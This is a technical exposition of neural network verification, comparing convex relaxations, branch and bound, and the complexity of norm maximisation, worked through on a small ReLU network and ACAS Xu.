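Suppose the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of h = ReLU(z) then consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners. Its sides are

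- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line through (l, 0) and (u, u).

Both neurons of the small network have l = −3 and u = 1, so the upper side is h ≤ (z + 3)/4. Adding the two upper sides gives

y1 = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2 + 6)/4 = 1 + x1/2 ≤ 1.5,

because z1 + z2 = 2x1 − 2. The terms in x2 cancel, which interval arithmetic can't exploit. The lower sides give y1 ≥ 0, and the same reasoning gives −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1. The triangle therefore proves the limit y1 ≤ 1.5, with nothing to spare, where the box only gave y1 ≤ 2.

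In a deeper network, a verifier finds such bounds by linear programming, with one extra variable and three inequalities per unstable neuron. The triangles depend on l and u for each neuron, so the verifier works through the layers in order and solves two linear programs per neuron, which get larger in later layers.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle. Zonotope methods enclose the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram instead, between two parallel lines of slope λ. The height of the parallelogram is the range of ReLU(z) − λz. For a slope between 0 and 1, this difference is 0 at z = 0, −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u. Raising λ increases the value at l and lowers the value at u, so the height is smallest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The lines are then

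λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l).

The program replaces h by the middle line plus a new generator that covers half the height. In the small network λ = ¼ and the height is ¾, so

- h1 = ⅛ + x1/4 + x2/4 + ⅜ε1
- h2 = ⅛ + x1/4 − x2/4 + ⅜ε2,

where ε1 and ε2 can take any value between −1 and 1. The outputs are

- y1 = ¼ + x1/2 + ⅜ε1 + ⅜ε2
- y2 = x2/2 + ⅜ε1 − ⅜ε2.

To find a range, the program adds the absolute values of the coefficients, which gives −1 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.5 and −1.25 ≤ y2 ≤ 1.25. The upper bound on y1 matches the triangle's, but the other three bounds are looser than the box's. The lower line of the parallelogram falls to −¾ at z = −3, so the zonotope contains negative values of h that no ReLU can produce.

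Propagating a zonotope through a network requires no linear programs. Each unstable neuron adds one generator, so a zonotope for an ACAS Xu network has at most 305 generators, with five for the inputs and one for each of the 300 neurons. An affine map multiplies every generator by the weight matrix.

### Backward linear bounds

DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, and CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keep the upper side of the triangle but replace the two lower sides with a single line h ≥ αz, where α lies between 0 and 1. With only one lower and one upper line per neuron, the program can bound an output by substitution:

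1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line.
3. It inserts the affine map of that layer, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and repeats the replacement.
4. When only the inputs remain, it takes the maximum over the input box, which it can read off from the signs of the coefficients.

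For y2 = h1 − h2 with α = 0, the program replaces h1 by (z1 + 3)/4 and h2 by 0. The result is (x1 + x2 + 2)/4, which is at most 1. The bounds on both outputs equal those from the triangle relaxation.

The bounds depend heavily on the slope α. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower bound on y1 becomes z1 + z2 = 2x1 − 2, whose minimum is −4, and y2 ranges from −3.5 to 3.5. DeepPoly chooses α = 0 if u < −l and α = 1 if u > −l, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound.

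Backward substitution multiplies about k matrices to bound all neurons of layer k, so the total work for L layers grows like L². The work for zonotopes can also grow like L², because generators accumulate. Backward substitution takes longer than interval propagation, but it avoids linear programming and runs well on graphics processors.

### No single order of precision

The table compares the relaxations for l = −3 and u = 1. Area refers to the region each relaxation allows in the (z, h) plane.

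| Relaxation | h is at least | h is at most | Area | Range of y1 | Range of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotope | z/4 | (z + 3)/4 | 3 | −1 to 1.5 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 0 | (z + 3)/4 | 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | z | (z + 3)/4 | 6 | −4 to 1.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| Triangle | 0 and z | (z + 3)/4 | 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 |

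The parallelogram has a smaller area than the box but doesn't lie inside it, so neither always gives tighter bounds. A program can compute both and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds. Here that gives 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.5 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1, the same bounds as the triangle relaxation.

Zonotopes can also be tighter than linear bounds. Suppose the network had a third output h1 − z1/4, with a connection that carries z1 past the ReLU. Its true range is 0 to ¾, and the zonotope gives exactly this range because the terms in z1 cancel. Linear bounds with α = 0 give a lower bound of −¼. If all the relaxations start from the same l and u, the triangle is at least as tight as the others because it lies inside each of their regions.

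Measurements on larger networks also show that neither zonotopes nor triangle relaxations are always tighter. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) compares the zonotopes of the tool CORA with the approximate stars of NNV, which use triangles for ReLU networks. On ACAS Xu, CORA's range for the first output was about 16 times as wide as NNV's. On random networks with tanh instead of ReLU, CORA's ranges were narrower than NNV's. CORA's were 10 to 36 percent wider than those of the paper's own method, and NNV's were 36 to 104 percent wider.

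### Approximate and relaxed stars

A star set can represent the triangle relaxation directly, because any linear inequalities can constrain its coefficients. For each unstable neuron, the approximate method of Tran and colleagues adds one coefficient for the neuron's output and three constraints for the sides of the triangle, instead of splitting the star in two as the exact method does. A star for an ACAS Xu network therefore ends with at most 305 coefficients and 910 constraints.

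For the small network, the result is

y = α3(1, 1) + α4(1, −1),

where α3 and α4 are the outputs of the hidden neurons and α1 and α2 remain the inputs. The constraints on α3 are α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2 − 1 and α3 ≤ (α1 + α2 + 2)/4, and those on α4 are the same with −α2 in place of α2. The set is a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). It excludes the point (0, 1), for example, which lies within the ranges of both outputs.

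The paper's text states the rule correctly, but the last constraint in the printed algorithm is wrong. If c is the centre's entry for the neuron, the constant on the right should be u(c − l)/(u − l), but the listing has ul(1 − c)/(u − l). For the first neuron of the small network, where c = −1, the listing's constant is −1.5 instead of 0.5. The constraint then forces α3 to be at most −1, which contradicts α3 ≥ 0 and leaves the star empty. An empty set avoids every forbidden region, so a program that followed the listing would report any property as verified, even a false one.

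Most of the computation goes into solving the linear programs that find each neuron's range. NNV's relaxed stars skip some of these programs and use estimates that are faster to compute. As *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* explains, a relaxation factor determines how many linear programs NNV skips, and a factor of 0 gives the ordinary approximate star.

Looser ranges make the triangles larger. If the computed upper bounds on z1 and z2 were 2 rather than 1, the upper side would become h ≤ 2(z + 3)/5, and the bound on y1 would rise from 1.5 to 2.4.

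### One convex hull per layer

Zago and colleagues also describe a vertex-based over-approximation that replaces the exact image with its convex hull after each layer. To find the hull's corners, the program takes the vertices and the points where edges cross the planes zi = 0, then applies ReLU to all of them.

In the small network, the diamond's corners and crossing points become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) after the ReLUs. The output is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives the exact ranges 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1. The hull is tighter than the pentagon because it is computed from both neurons together.

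With three or more neurons in a layer, however, the algorithm as printed can miss reachable outputs. For example, the set of pre-ReLU values defined by −1 ≤ z1, z2 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ z3 ≤ z1 + z2 + 3 contains (0, 0, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The planes z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 meet the top face at this point, but no edge passes through it, so the algorithm doesn't add it. The points it keeps with h1 = h2 = 0 have h3 of at most 2. The convex hull of all the kept points therefore excludes (0, 0, 3), and the method is unsound. The paper's exact version has the same gap, since it adds only the origin to the edge crossings. Cutting at one plane at a time would fix this. The cut at z1 = 0 creates a new edge from (0, 1, 4) to (0, −1, 2), and the plane z2 = 0 crosses that edge at (0, 0, 3).

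Merging also failed to save work in the paper's test on an ACAS Xu network. At the third layer, the single hull had 313,286 vertices, while the exact method had 2,502 vertices across 149 sets. Two variants that merged only some of the sets had 21,977 and 85,404 vertices.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex set around the graph of one ReLU. A method that encloses each neuron's graph in its own convex set can therefore do no better than triangles with the tightest possible l and u. In the small network, the best bound such a method can prove is y1 ≤ 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

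The input (1, 0) shows where the error comes from. Both neurons receive 0 and should output 0, but the triangle also contains the point (0, ¾), which lies on the segment from (−3, 0) to (1, 1). The relaxation therefore lets both neurons output ¾ at once, which gives y1 = 1.5. No inequality in only z1 and h1, or only z2 and h2, can exclude the point (0, ¾) without also excluding real behaviour of the network.

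In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and measured how much the best result possible within it would help. Computing this result for networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs took more than 22 years of processor time. A network's true robustness lies between what a verifier can prove and what an attack, a search for harmful inputs, can break. The optimal relaxation closed little of this gap, whether the networks had ordinary or robust training, so faster or better-tuned versions of the same idea could not have gained much.

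### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every actual run of the network but removes part of the relaxation. To get past the barrier, it must involve the z and h of more than one neuron.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time but relates its output to the individual inputs of the neuron rather than to their weighted sum z. In the small network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 at the corner (1, 1) of the input square and 0 at the other three. It is convex, so it lies below any plane that is at least as high at all four corners. This gives two valid inequalities,

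h1 ≤ (1 + x1)/2 and h1 ≤ (1 + x2)/2.

The upper side of the triangle, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/4, is only the average of h1 ≤ (1 + x1)/2 and h1 ≤ (1 + x2)/2. The second neuron similarly satisfies h2 ≤ (1 − x2)/2. Adding this to h1 ≤ (1 + x2)/2 gives y1 ≤ 1, the exact maximum.

The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron. A program therefore solves the triangle relaxation first, then looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. In the paper's tests, a fast algorithm with these inequalities proved more than the strongest method that the barrier allows.

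### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations enclose the joint behaviour of a group of neurons. In the small network, z1 + z2 is never positive, so at most one neuron is on and h1 + h2 ≤ 1. This inequality also gives the exact maximum of y1. If the analysis ignored the relation between z1 and z2 and used only the fact that each lies between −3 and 1, both neurons could output 1 at once, and a joint relaxation would be no tighter than two separate triangles.

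The k-ReLU method groups up to k unstable neurons at a time. Larger groups can give tighter bounds but take much more computation, so experiments can't easily show whether a large enough group would always give exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that it would not. They show that even the best possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of all the neurons in a layer together, can have arbitrarily large error.

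The small network can illustrate their argument. Add another layer that computes

|y1 − 1| + |y2|,

which takes two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the V of reachable outputs, |y2| = y1 and y1 is at most 1, so the sum is always 1. But the convex hull of the V contains (1, 0), where the sum is 0. Inequalities for the new layer can't remove this point, because they must cover every point that the earlier layers pass on. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the new output by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

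Relaxing two, three or any fixed number of adjacent layers together doesn't solve the problem either, and Mao and colleagues extend the result to networks with other common activation functions, such as tanh. They also prove two ways to make the bounds exact:

- Someone can add ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but make it easier to bound. The number of extra neurons grows only polynomially. Relaxing neurons one at a time can't achieve this, and can't even give exact bounds for any network that computes the maximum of two numbers.
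- A program can divide the input set into polytopes. In the example, cutting the square at x2 = 0 leaves one arm of the V in each half. An arm is already convex, so the hull adds no points and the lower bound becomes 1. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer such parts than single-neuron ones.

For functions of one variable, the relaxations are easier to rank. Baader and colleagues show that, for both triangles and DeepPoly's linear bounds, every convex piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that the method bounds exactly. With multi-neuron relaxations, this holds for all piecewise linear functions of one variable, and a single-layer network is enough.

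### Quadratic constraints

Khalife and colleagues use quadratic inequalities, which can describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(z − h) ≥ 0.

The first two constraints make the product h(z − h) at most zero, so the third forces it to equal zero. Then either h = 0 or h = z, which excludes the interior of the triangle.

These conditions are enough to find the exact maximum of y1 in the small network. Adding h1(z1 − h1) ≥ 0 and h2(z2 − h2) ≥ 0, and rewriting the sum in terms of inputs and outputs, gives

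y1 ≤ x1y1 + x2y2 − (y1² + y2²)/2
 = (x1² + x2²)/2 − ((x1 − y1)² + (x2 − y2)²)/2.

The last term subtracts squares, so y1 ≤ (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1. The barrier doesn't apply because the squares combine inputs and outputs of the whole network, even though each condition concerns a single neuron.

In larger networks, a solver searches for such a proof by semidefinite programming. It chooses non-negative multipliers for the constraints so that what remains is a sum of squares, and minimises the resulting bound. This bound is sound, but the method is incomplete because a proof of this form may not exist for the true maximum.

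The paper adds constraints that relate up to ten neurons to one another, and a polytope computed around each hidden layer to tighten the ranges of the neurons in the next. The table shows the average width of the computed range for the "clear of conflict" score, over the ACAS Xu networks and the input set of property 1.

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Quadratic, with neuron groups and layer polytopes | 93.1 |
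| Quadratic, with neuron groups | 128.2 |
| Quadratic, one neuron at a time | 182.2 |
| Approximate stars (NNV) | 332.0 |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373.3 |
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 |

The ranges for the other four scores have nearly the same ratios. The tightest version took 258 seconds of solver time per bound, not counting the time spent on the layer polytopes. Each network has five outputs with two bounds each, so computing all ten in sequence would take about 43 minutes, while the other three tools took less than six seconds per network. The one-neuron version took 8.3 seconds per bound and produced ranges roughly half as wide as those from stars and linear bounds, so it offers the better trade-off between time and tightness of the two versions.

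The layer polytopes can also help other methods. When the researchers gave the resulting neuron ranges to α-CROWN, its output ranges shrank by about a third. But the comparison covers only single passes without splitting, and a tool that splits the problem can tighten its bounds further.

### Branch and bound on neurons

A verifier can split one unstable neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 instead of using a tighter relaxation. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle. Branch and bound repeats this splitting only in cases where the bounds are still too loose to determine whether the property holds.

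Suppose the specification for the small network were y1 ≤ 1.2, which the triangle can't prove. The verifier splits on the first neuron:

- **Off:** h1 = 0, so y1 = h2 ≤ 1.
- **On:** h1 = z1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Under this condition z2 is never positive, so h2 = 0 and y1 = z1 ≤ 1.

One split therefore proves the property. A linear program uses the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1 automatically, but simple backward substitution ignores it and still gives z2 ≤ 1, from the corner (1, −1), where the first neuron is off. A version called β-CROWN corrects this by adding a non-negative multiple β of the split condition to the bound. In the second case z1 ≥ 0, so z2 ≤ z2 + βz1. With β = 1 the right side is 2x1 − 2, which is at most 0, so the second neuron is off.

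If the verifier continues until every neuron is fixed, the network is affine in each remaining case and linear programming can settle that case exactly, so branch and bound is complete. With U unstable neurons it may need 2^U cases, but it drops a case as soon as a bound settles it. With a tighter relaxation, the verifier drops cases earlier but takes longer on each one. The number of cases doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs, as it would with a grid over the inputs, so splitting on neurons is attractive for images, which have many inputs.

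The choice of neuron affects how many cases remain. One simple score is the area of the neuron's triangle, −lu/2, which is 1.5 for both neurons of the small network. Zhang and Xu use the same score for their hybrid zonotopes and note that BaBSR or FSB, two rules for choosing where to split, could replace it.

Some properties hold if any one of several conditions is met. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, holds if at least one of the other four scores is no higher than the score for "clear of conflict". Khalife and colleagues subtract the "clear of conflict" score from each of the other four and look for non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of these differences is never positive. At least one difference must then be zero or negative at every input, though which one may vary between inputs. If the method finds no such weights, it splits the input set, which is practical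 with five inputs. It proved properties 1, 3 and 4 for all networks to which they apply. The layer polytopes take a lot of computation, so Khalife and colleagues also suggest computing them only once, before any splitting. This works because bounds that hold for the whole input set also hold for every part of it.

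## Why the largest norm is found at a vertex, and when there are too many vertices

The limit y1 ≤ 1.2 applies to a single output. Other specifications limit the size of the whole output vector, such as the combined force of several motors or, in the method of Xiang and Shao, the difference between the outputs of two networks. Checking such a limit requires finding the largest norm over the reachable set. On a polytope, it is enough to compute the norm at each vertex.

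### The proof

The proof uses two properties of norms. Multiplying a vector by a number t multiplies its norm by |t|, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. Suppose a polytope has the vertices v1, …, vk. Every point y in it is a weighted average λ1v1 + … + λkvk, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Therefore

‖y‖ ≤ λ1‖v1‖ + … + λk‖vk‖ ≤ max(‖v1‖, …, ‖vk‖).

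The first step follows from the two properties, and the second holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. So a vertex has the largest norm of any point in the polytope.

The exact reachable set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polytopes, so a program finds the largest norm among the vertices of each polytope and takes the maximum over all the polytopes. The V of the small network has the vertices (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The last two have infinity norm 1, 2-norm √2 and 1-norm 2, which are the maxima over all reachable outputs.

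Filling the gap between the arms of the V does not change the largest norm, because every vertex of the convex hull of a union is a vertex of one of the pieces. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) contains many unreachable points, but it gives all three maxima exactly.

### Bounded pieces and closed boundaries

The largest norm is found at a vertex only if every piece is bounded. For example, the half-line from (0, 0) through (1, 1) has a single vertex, whose norm is 0, but it contains points of arbitrarily large norm. Affine maps send bounded sets to bounded sets, so this problem arises only if the input set is unbounded.

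Each piece must also contain its boundary. The region x1 + x2 > 1, where the first neuron is on, leaves out the line x1 + x2 = 1. A program can safely replace > with ≥, because the network is continuous and neighbouring regions give the same output on their common border. If the input set excludes part of its boundary, the output norm may approach its least upper bound without reaching it. With both inputs strictly below 1, for example, the small network's outputs come arbitrarily close to (1, 1) but never reach it. The least upper bound on the 2-norm is then √2, and a limit ‖y‖ ≤ c still holds exactly when √2 ≤ c.

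Bauer's maximum principle is the general result that a continuous convex function on a closed, bounded, convex set attains its maximum at an extreme point, which is a point that doesn't lie between two others in the set. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. The extreme points of a polytope are its vertices. The distance ‖y − y0‖ from a desired output y0 is also continuous and convex, so it too attains its maximum over a polytope at a vertex.

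The smallest norm may not be at a vertex. On the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the 2-norm is √2 at both ends but only 1 in the middle. The largest norm can occur at other points as well as at a vertex. For example, the infinity norm is 1 everywhere on this segment.

### Testing the corners of the input set is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that running the network at the corners of the input box is enough. The network

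1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is a counterexample. On the interval from −1 to 1 it outputs 0 at both ends and 1 at x = 0. Someone who tested only the ends would conclude that the largest output is 0.

The norm is convex as a function of the network's output, but ‖f(x)‖ is certain to be convex in the input x only where the network is affine. Elsewhere the network can bend the result in either direction, so it is a mistake to treat ‖f(x)‖ as convex over all inputs. In the example, the network is affine from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The ends of these intervals are −1, 0 and 1, and evaluating the network at 0 gives the maximum norm.

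The mistake would go unnoticed in the small network. Its three regions have seven different corners: the four corners of the input square, and (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The last three all give the output (0, 0), so the corners of the square happen to be enough to find the largest norm. This is because y1 = h1 + h2 is a sum of two convex functions of the input, and |y2| = y1 at every reachable output, so each of the three norms is a fixed multiple of y1.

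Working with the vertices of the regions also avoids eliminating variables, the hardest step in computing the output set. Every vertex of a polytope's image under an affine map is the image of at least one of the polytope's vertices, so a program can find the largest norm by running the network at every vertex of every region and comparing the norms. Hyperlyve and the face lattice method already compute these vertices.

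### What the enclosures give

The table compares the largest norms over the exact set with those over three of its enclosures.

| Set | Infinity norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.5 | √2.5 ≈ 1.58 | 2 |
| Zonotope | 1.5 | √2.5 ≈ 1.58 | 2 |
| Layer-by-layer box | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 3 |

The triangle relaxation gives a pentagon whose vertex (1.5, 0.5) has the largest infinity norm and 2-norm. The pentagon's largest 1-norm, 2, is exact because |y1| + |y2| equals the larger of 2h1 and 2h2, and the relaxation has the correct maximum for each hidden neuron. The box overestimates the 1-norm because it adds the largest y1, which occurs only when both neurons are on, to the largest |y2|, which occurs only when one of them is off. Interval arithmetic can avoid this overestimate by bounding y1 + y2 = 2h1 and y1 − y2 = 2h2 directly on the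 hidden box, which also gives 2.

Every vertex of an exact piece is the network's output for some input. The vertex (1, 1) is the output for the input (1, 1), so anyone can confirm the maximum by running the network on that input. This input is a witness, and if the norm exceeds the permitted limit, it is also a counterexample to the specification.

A vertex of an enclosure may not be an output of the network for any input. The network can't output (1.5, 0.5), for example, or the box's corner (2, 1). An approximate star also stores the input coefficients, which are x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 at (1.5, 0.5). Running the network at that input gives (1, 1), with a 2-norm of √2. The true maximum is therefore between 1.41, from this run, and 1.58, from the relaxation. This means the network satisfies a limit of 1.6 and violates a limit of 1.4, but to decide a limit of 1.5, the program has to refine the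 enclosure.

### The cost for each norm

If a program has already listed the vertices, it only has to compute the norm of each one and keep the largest. For a box, it doesn't need the list, because each coordinate can take its largest absolute value independently of the others. The largest norm is therefore the norm of the vector with entries max(|li|, |ui|). For the box in the table, this vector is (2, 1).

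Half-space form and star sets don't list the vertices, so the amount of computation needed to find the largest norm depends on the shape of the norm's unit ball, the set of vectors with norm at most 1. If the ball has flat sides, the norm is the largest of finitely many linear functions, one for each side. Maximising each function takes one linear program. The ball of the infinity norm is a cube with 2m sides, which correspond to the functions y1, −y1, …, ym, −ym. The ball of the 1-norm is the cross-polytope, whose 2^m sides correspond to the functions ±y1 ± … ± ym.

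| Polytope stored as | Infinity norm | 1-norm | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Formula | Formula | Formula |
| List of vertices | Compare vertices | Compare vertices | Compare vertices |
| Half-space form or star set | 2m linear programs | 2^m linear programs | NP-hard |
| Zonotope | 2m sums | 2^m sums | NP-hard |

These counts are for a single polytope, and an exact reachable set may contain thousands. An ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, so the infinity norm takes 10 linear programs per polytope and the 1-norm takes 32. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the infinity norm takes 2,000 per polytope, but the 1-norm takes 2^1000, or about 10^301.

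The ball of the 2-norm is round, so a finite list of linear functions can only approximate it. In two dimensions, for example, we can compute how far the polytope extends in each of eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart. Every vector lies within 22.5 degrees of one of these directions, so the largest of the eight distances is at least cos 22.5°, or about 92 percent, of the polytope's maximum 2-norm.

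Knauer, König and Werner (2018), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, use the same idea in d dimensions. Their method solves on the order of β^d linear programs to guarantee a fraction (β − 1)/β of the largest norm. Guaranteeing 90 percent takes about 100,000 linear programs for five outputs and about 10^20 for twenty.

### Why the 2-norm is hard without any ReLUs

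The difficulty in the last column arises even in a network without ReLUs, where no neurons switch on or off. Take a graph with n points, and build such a network with one input xi between −1 and 1 for each point and one output xi − xj for each edge between points i and j. The largest 2-norm occurs at a corner of the input box, where every input is 1 or −1, so the inputs divide the points into two groups. An edge within a group gives the output 0, and an edge between the groups gives 2 or −2. The squared norm is therefore four times the number of edges between the groups.

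Finding the largest 2-norm thus means finding the division that separates the most edges, an NP-hard problem called maximum cut. If the graph is a triangle, any division separates at most two of the three edges, so the largest 2-norm is √8. The largest infinity norm is easy to find here because it is 2 for every graph with at least one edge.

Mangasarian and Shiau proved in 1986 that maximising the p-norm over a polytope in half-space form is NP-hard for every whole number p, including p = 1, if the dimension can grow. *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* (Bodlaender, Gritzmann and colleagues, 1990) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for parallelotopes centred at the origin. A parallelotope is a slanted box, or equivalently a zonotope with as many independent generators as dimensions, so the problem is hard even for the simplest full-dimensional zonotopes.

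The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for the 2-norm if the sides of the box meet at right angles, whichever way the box is turned. The expansion of the norm shows why right angles help. At a vertex of a zonotope with centre c and generators g1, …, gn, every multiplier εi is 1 or −1. If the generators are perpendicular,

‖c + ε1g1 + … + εngn‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖g1‖² + … + ‖gn‖² + 2ε1(c·g1) + … + 2εn(c·gn).

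A program can choose each sign separately to make its term positive. If two generators are not perpendicular, the expansion also contains the term 2εiεj(gi·gj), so the best choice for one sign depends on the others.

### Does a small number of dimensions help?

Many networks have only a few outputs, so NP-hardness in high dimensions may not matter for them. When the dimension d is fixed, a program can list all the vertices of a polytope defined by n linear inequalities in polynomial time. At least d of the inequalities hold with equality at each vertex, so there are at most C(n, d) vertices. Knauer and colleagues give the running time of this approach as O(n^d) and call it impractical for large n, even when d is moderate.

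An ACAS Xu region has 310 inequalities in five input dimensions, which allows up to 23 billion combinations of five. But by Gaines and Bi's average, at most about ten of the inequalities form borders, which allows at most 252 combinations. For such a network, the number of regions is a greater obstacle than the number of vertices per region.

A better algorithm would keep the dimension d out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · n^c, where c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Maximising the 1-norm is in FPT because it takes 2^d linear programs, each solvable in polynomial time. Knauer and colleagues prove that maximising the p-norm is W[1]-hard for every integer p ≥ 2, so no such algorithm exists unless FPT = W[1], which few complexity theorists expect.

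The standard W[1]-hard problem is the clique problem, which asks whether a graph with n points contains k points that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k points takes time of order n^k. Knauer and colleagues translate a clique problem into a norm problem. For the 2-norm, the construction works as follows:

1. It uses k planes, which makes 2k coordinates. In each plane it draws a polygon with 2n corners on the unit circle, and assigns two opposite corners to each point of the graph.
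2. Apart from the corners, the polygon lies strictly inside the circle. A vector can therefore have a squared norm of k only if it sits at a corner in every plane, and so selects k points of the graph.
3. For every two points that no edge joins, extra inequalities cut off the vectors that select both. Further inequalities prevent a vector from selecting the same point twice.

The largest squared norm is k exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k. The number of dimensions depends only on k, so an algorithm that was fast in few dimensions would also find small cliques quickly. The argument fails for p = 1 because the unit "circle" of the 1-norm is a square, so points between two corners of the polygon can also have norm 1 without corresponding to a selection.

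Knauer and colleagues use the same proof technique to show that, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1], no approximation scheme has a running time polynomial in both β and n multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. For a fixed accuracy, however, the method with β^d linear programs is in FPT.

### Optimising without listing every piece

A program that only needs the maximum can skip most of the pieces. MarabouOpt, the optimiser that Strong and colleagues built from Marabou, searches the activation patterns by branch and bound.

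Such a search generally keeps the best value found so far by running the network and compares it with the upper bound for each case. If the bound is no higher than this value, no input in that case can improve the result, so the search drops the case and all the regions it contains. Otherwise, it fixes the state of another neuron.

To maximise y1 in the small network, the program might start by evaluating the network at (1, 1), which gives y1 = 1. The split that proved y1 ≤ 1.2 lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to 1, which equals the value already found, so the search ends with the exact maximum.

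Strong and colleagues define the problem for a linear objective c·f(x), so norms have to be reformulated. For the infinity norm, the program can maximise each yi and each −yi in turn. For the 1-norm, an extra layer of 2m neurons can make the norm itself an output, because |yi| = ReLU(yi) + ReLU(−yi), and a single search can then maximise it. There are still 2^m combinations of signs, but the search can rule out many of them at once. For nonlinear objectives such as y², Strong and colleagues suggest adding layers that approximate the function. A guaranteed bound on the 2-norm would then also have to account for the approximation error.

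Good early runs help the search drop more patterns. Attack algorithms can find them by following the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step to the edge of the input set, and projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. Neither is guaranteed to find the maximum. For example, at the input (0, 0) both neurons of the small network are off, so the gradient of y1 is zero. An attack that starts there doesn't move and returns 0, although the maximum is 1.

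MIPVerify, another exact optimiser, encodes the whole network as one mixed-integer program and tightens the neurons' bounds step by step. Strong and colleagues describe the two optimisers' performance as complementary, since neither was better throughout their tests.

They also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest change to an input that produces a forbidden output. Suppose outputs with y1 ≥ 0.5 are forbidden and the original input is (0, 0). On the upper arm of the V, y1 ≥ 0.5 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The smallest change in the infinity norm raises both inputs to 0.75. Minimising a norm is much easier than maximising it, because on each affine piece a single linear program finds the smallest infinity norm or 1-norm. The reverse problem is therefore hard only because of the number of pieces.

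### The hardness of verification itself

Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete uses networks whose number of inputs grows with the size of the logical formula they encode. Sälzer and Lange also proved verification NP-hard. Neither proof shows whether verification is easier for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of inputs.

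They consider networks with d inputs, one output and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each. The simplest verification question is whether any input gives a positive output. A program can answer it by enumerating the regions, of which there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d). For a network the size of an ACAS Xu network, this bound is 50^30, or about 10^51, far above the 39,835 regions that Yarbrough and colleagues found in one such network.

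Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for a single hidden layer. This answers an open question posed at a 2025 conference. With more hidden layers, the problem is hard for higher levels of a hierarchy that starts with W[1]. If the depth can grow, it is NP-hard even for networks with one input. A layer can fold an interval in half, so the number of affine pieces along a line can double with every layer.

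Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is as hard as deciding whether the maximum is positive. For example, an algorithm that always found an output of at least a thousandth of the maximum could also be used to decide this.

Their paper also connects verification with norms over zonotopes. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Take y1 = h1 + h2 in the small network, this time over the whole plane, where both neurons can be on. Its gradient is (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (2, 0), depending on which neurons are on, and these four points are the corners of a zonotope. The Lipschitz constant for the 2-norm is the largest 2-norm among these points, which is 2. On the input square, where (2, 0) never occurs, it is √2. Froese and colleagues report that several independent papers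 have recently proved that maximising a p-norm over a zonotope is W[1]-hard for p strictly between 1 and infinity.

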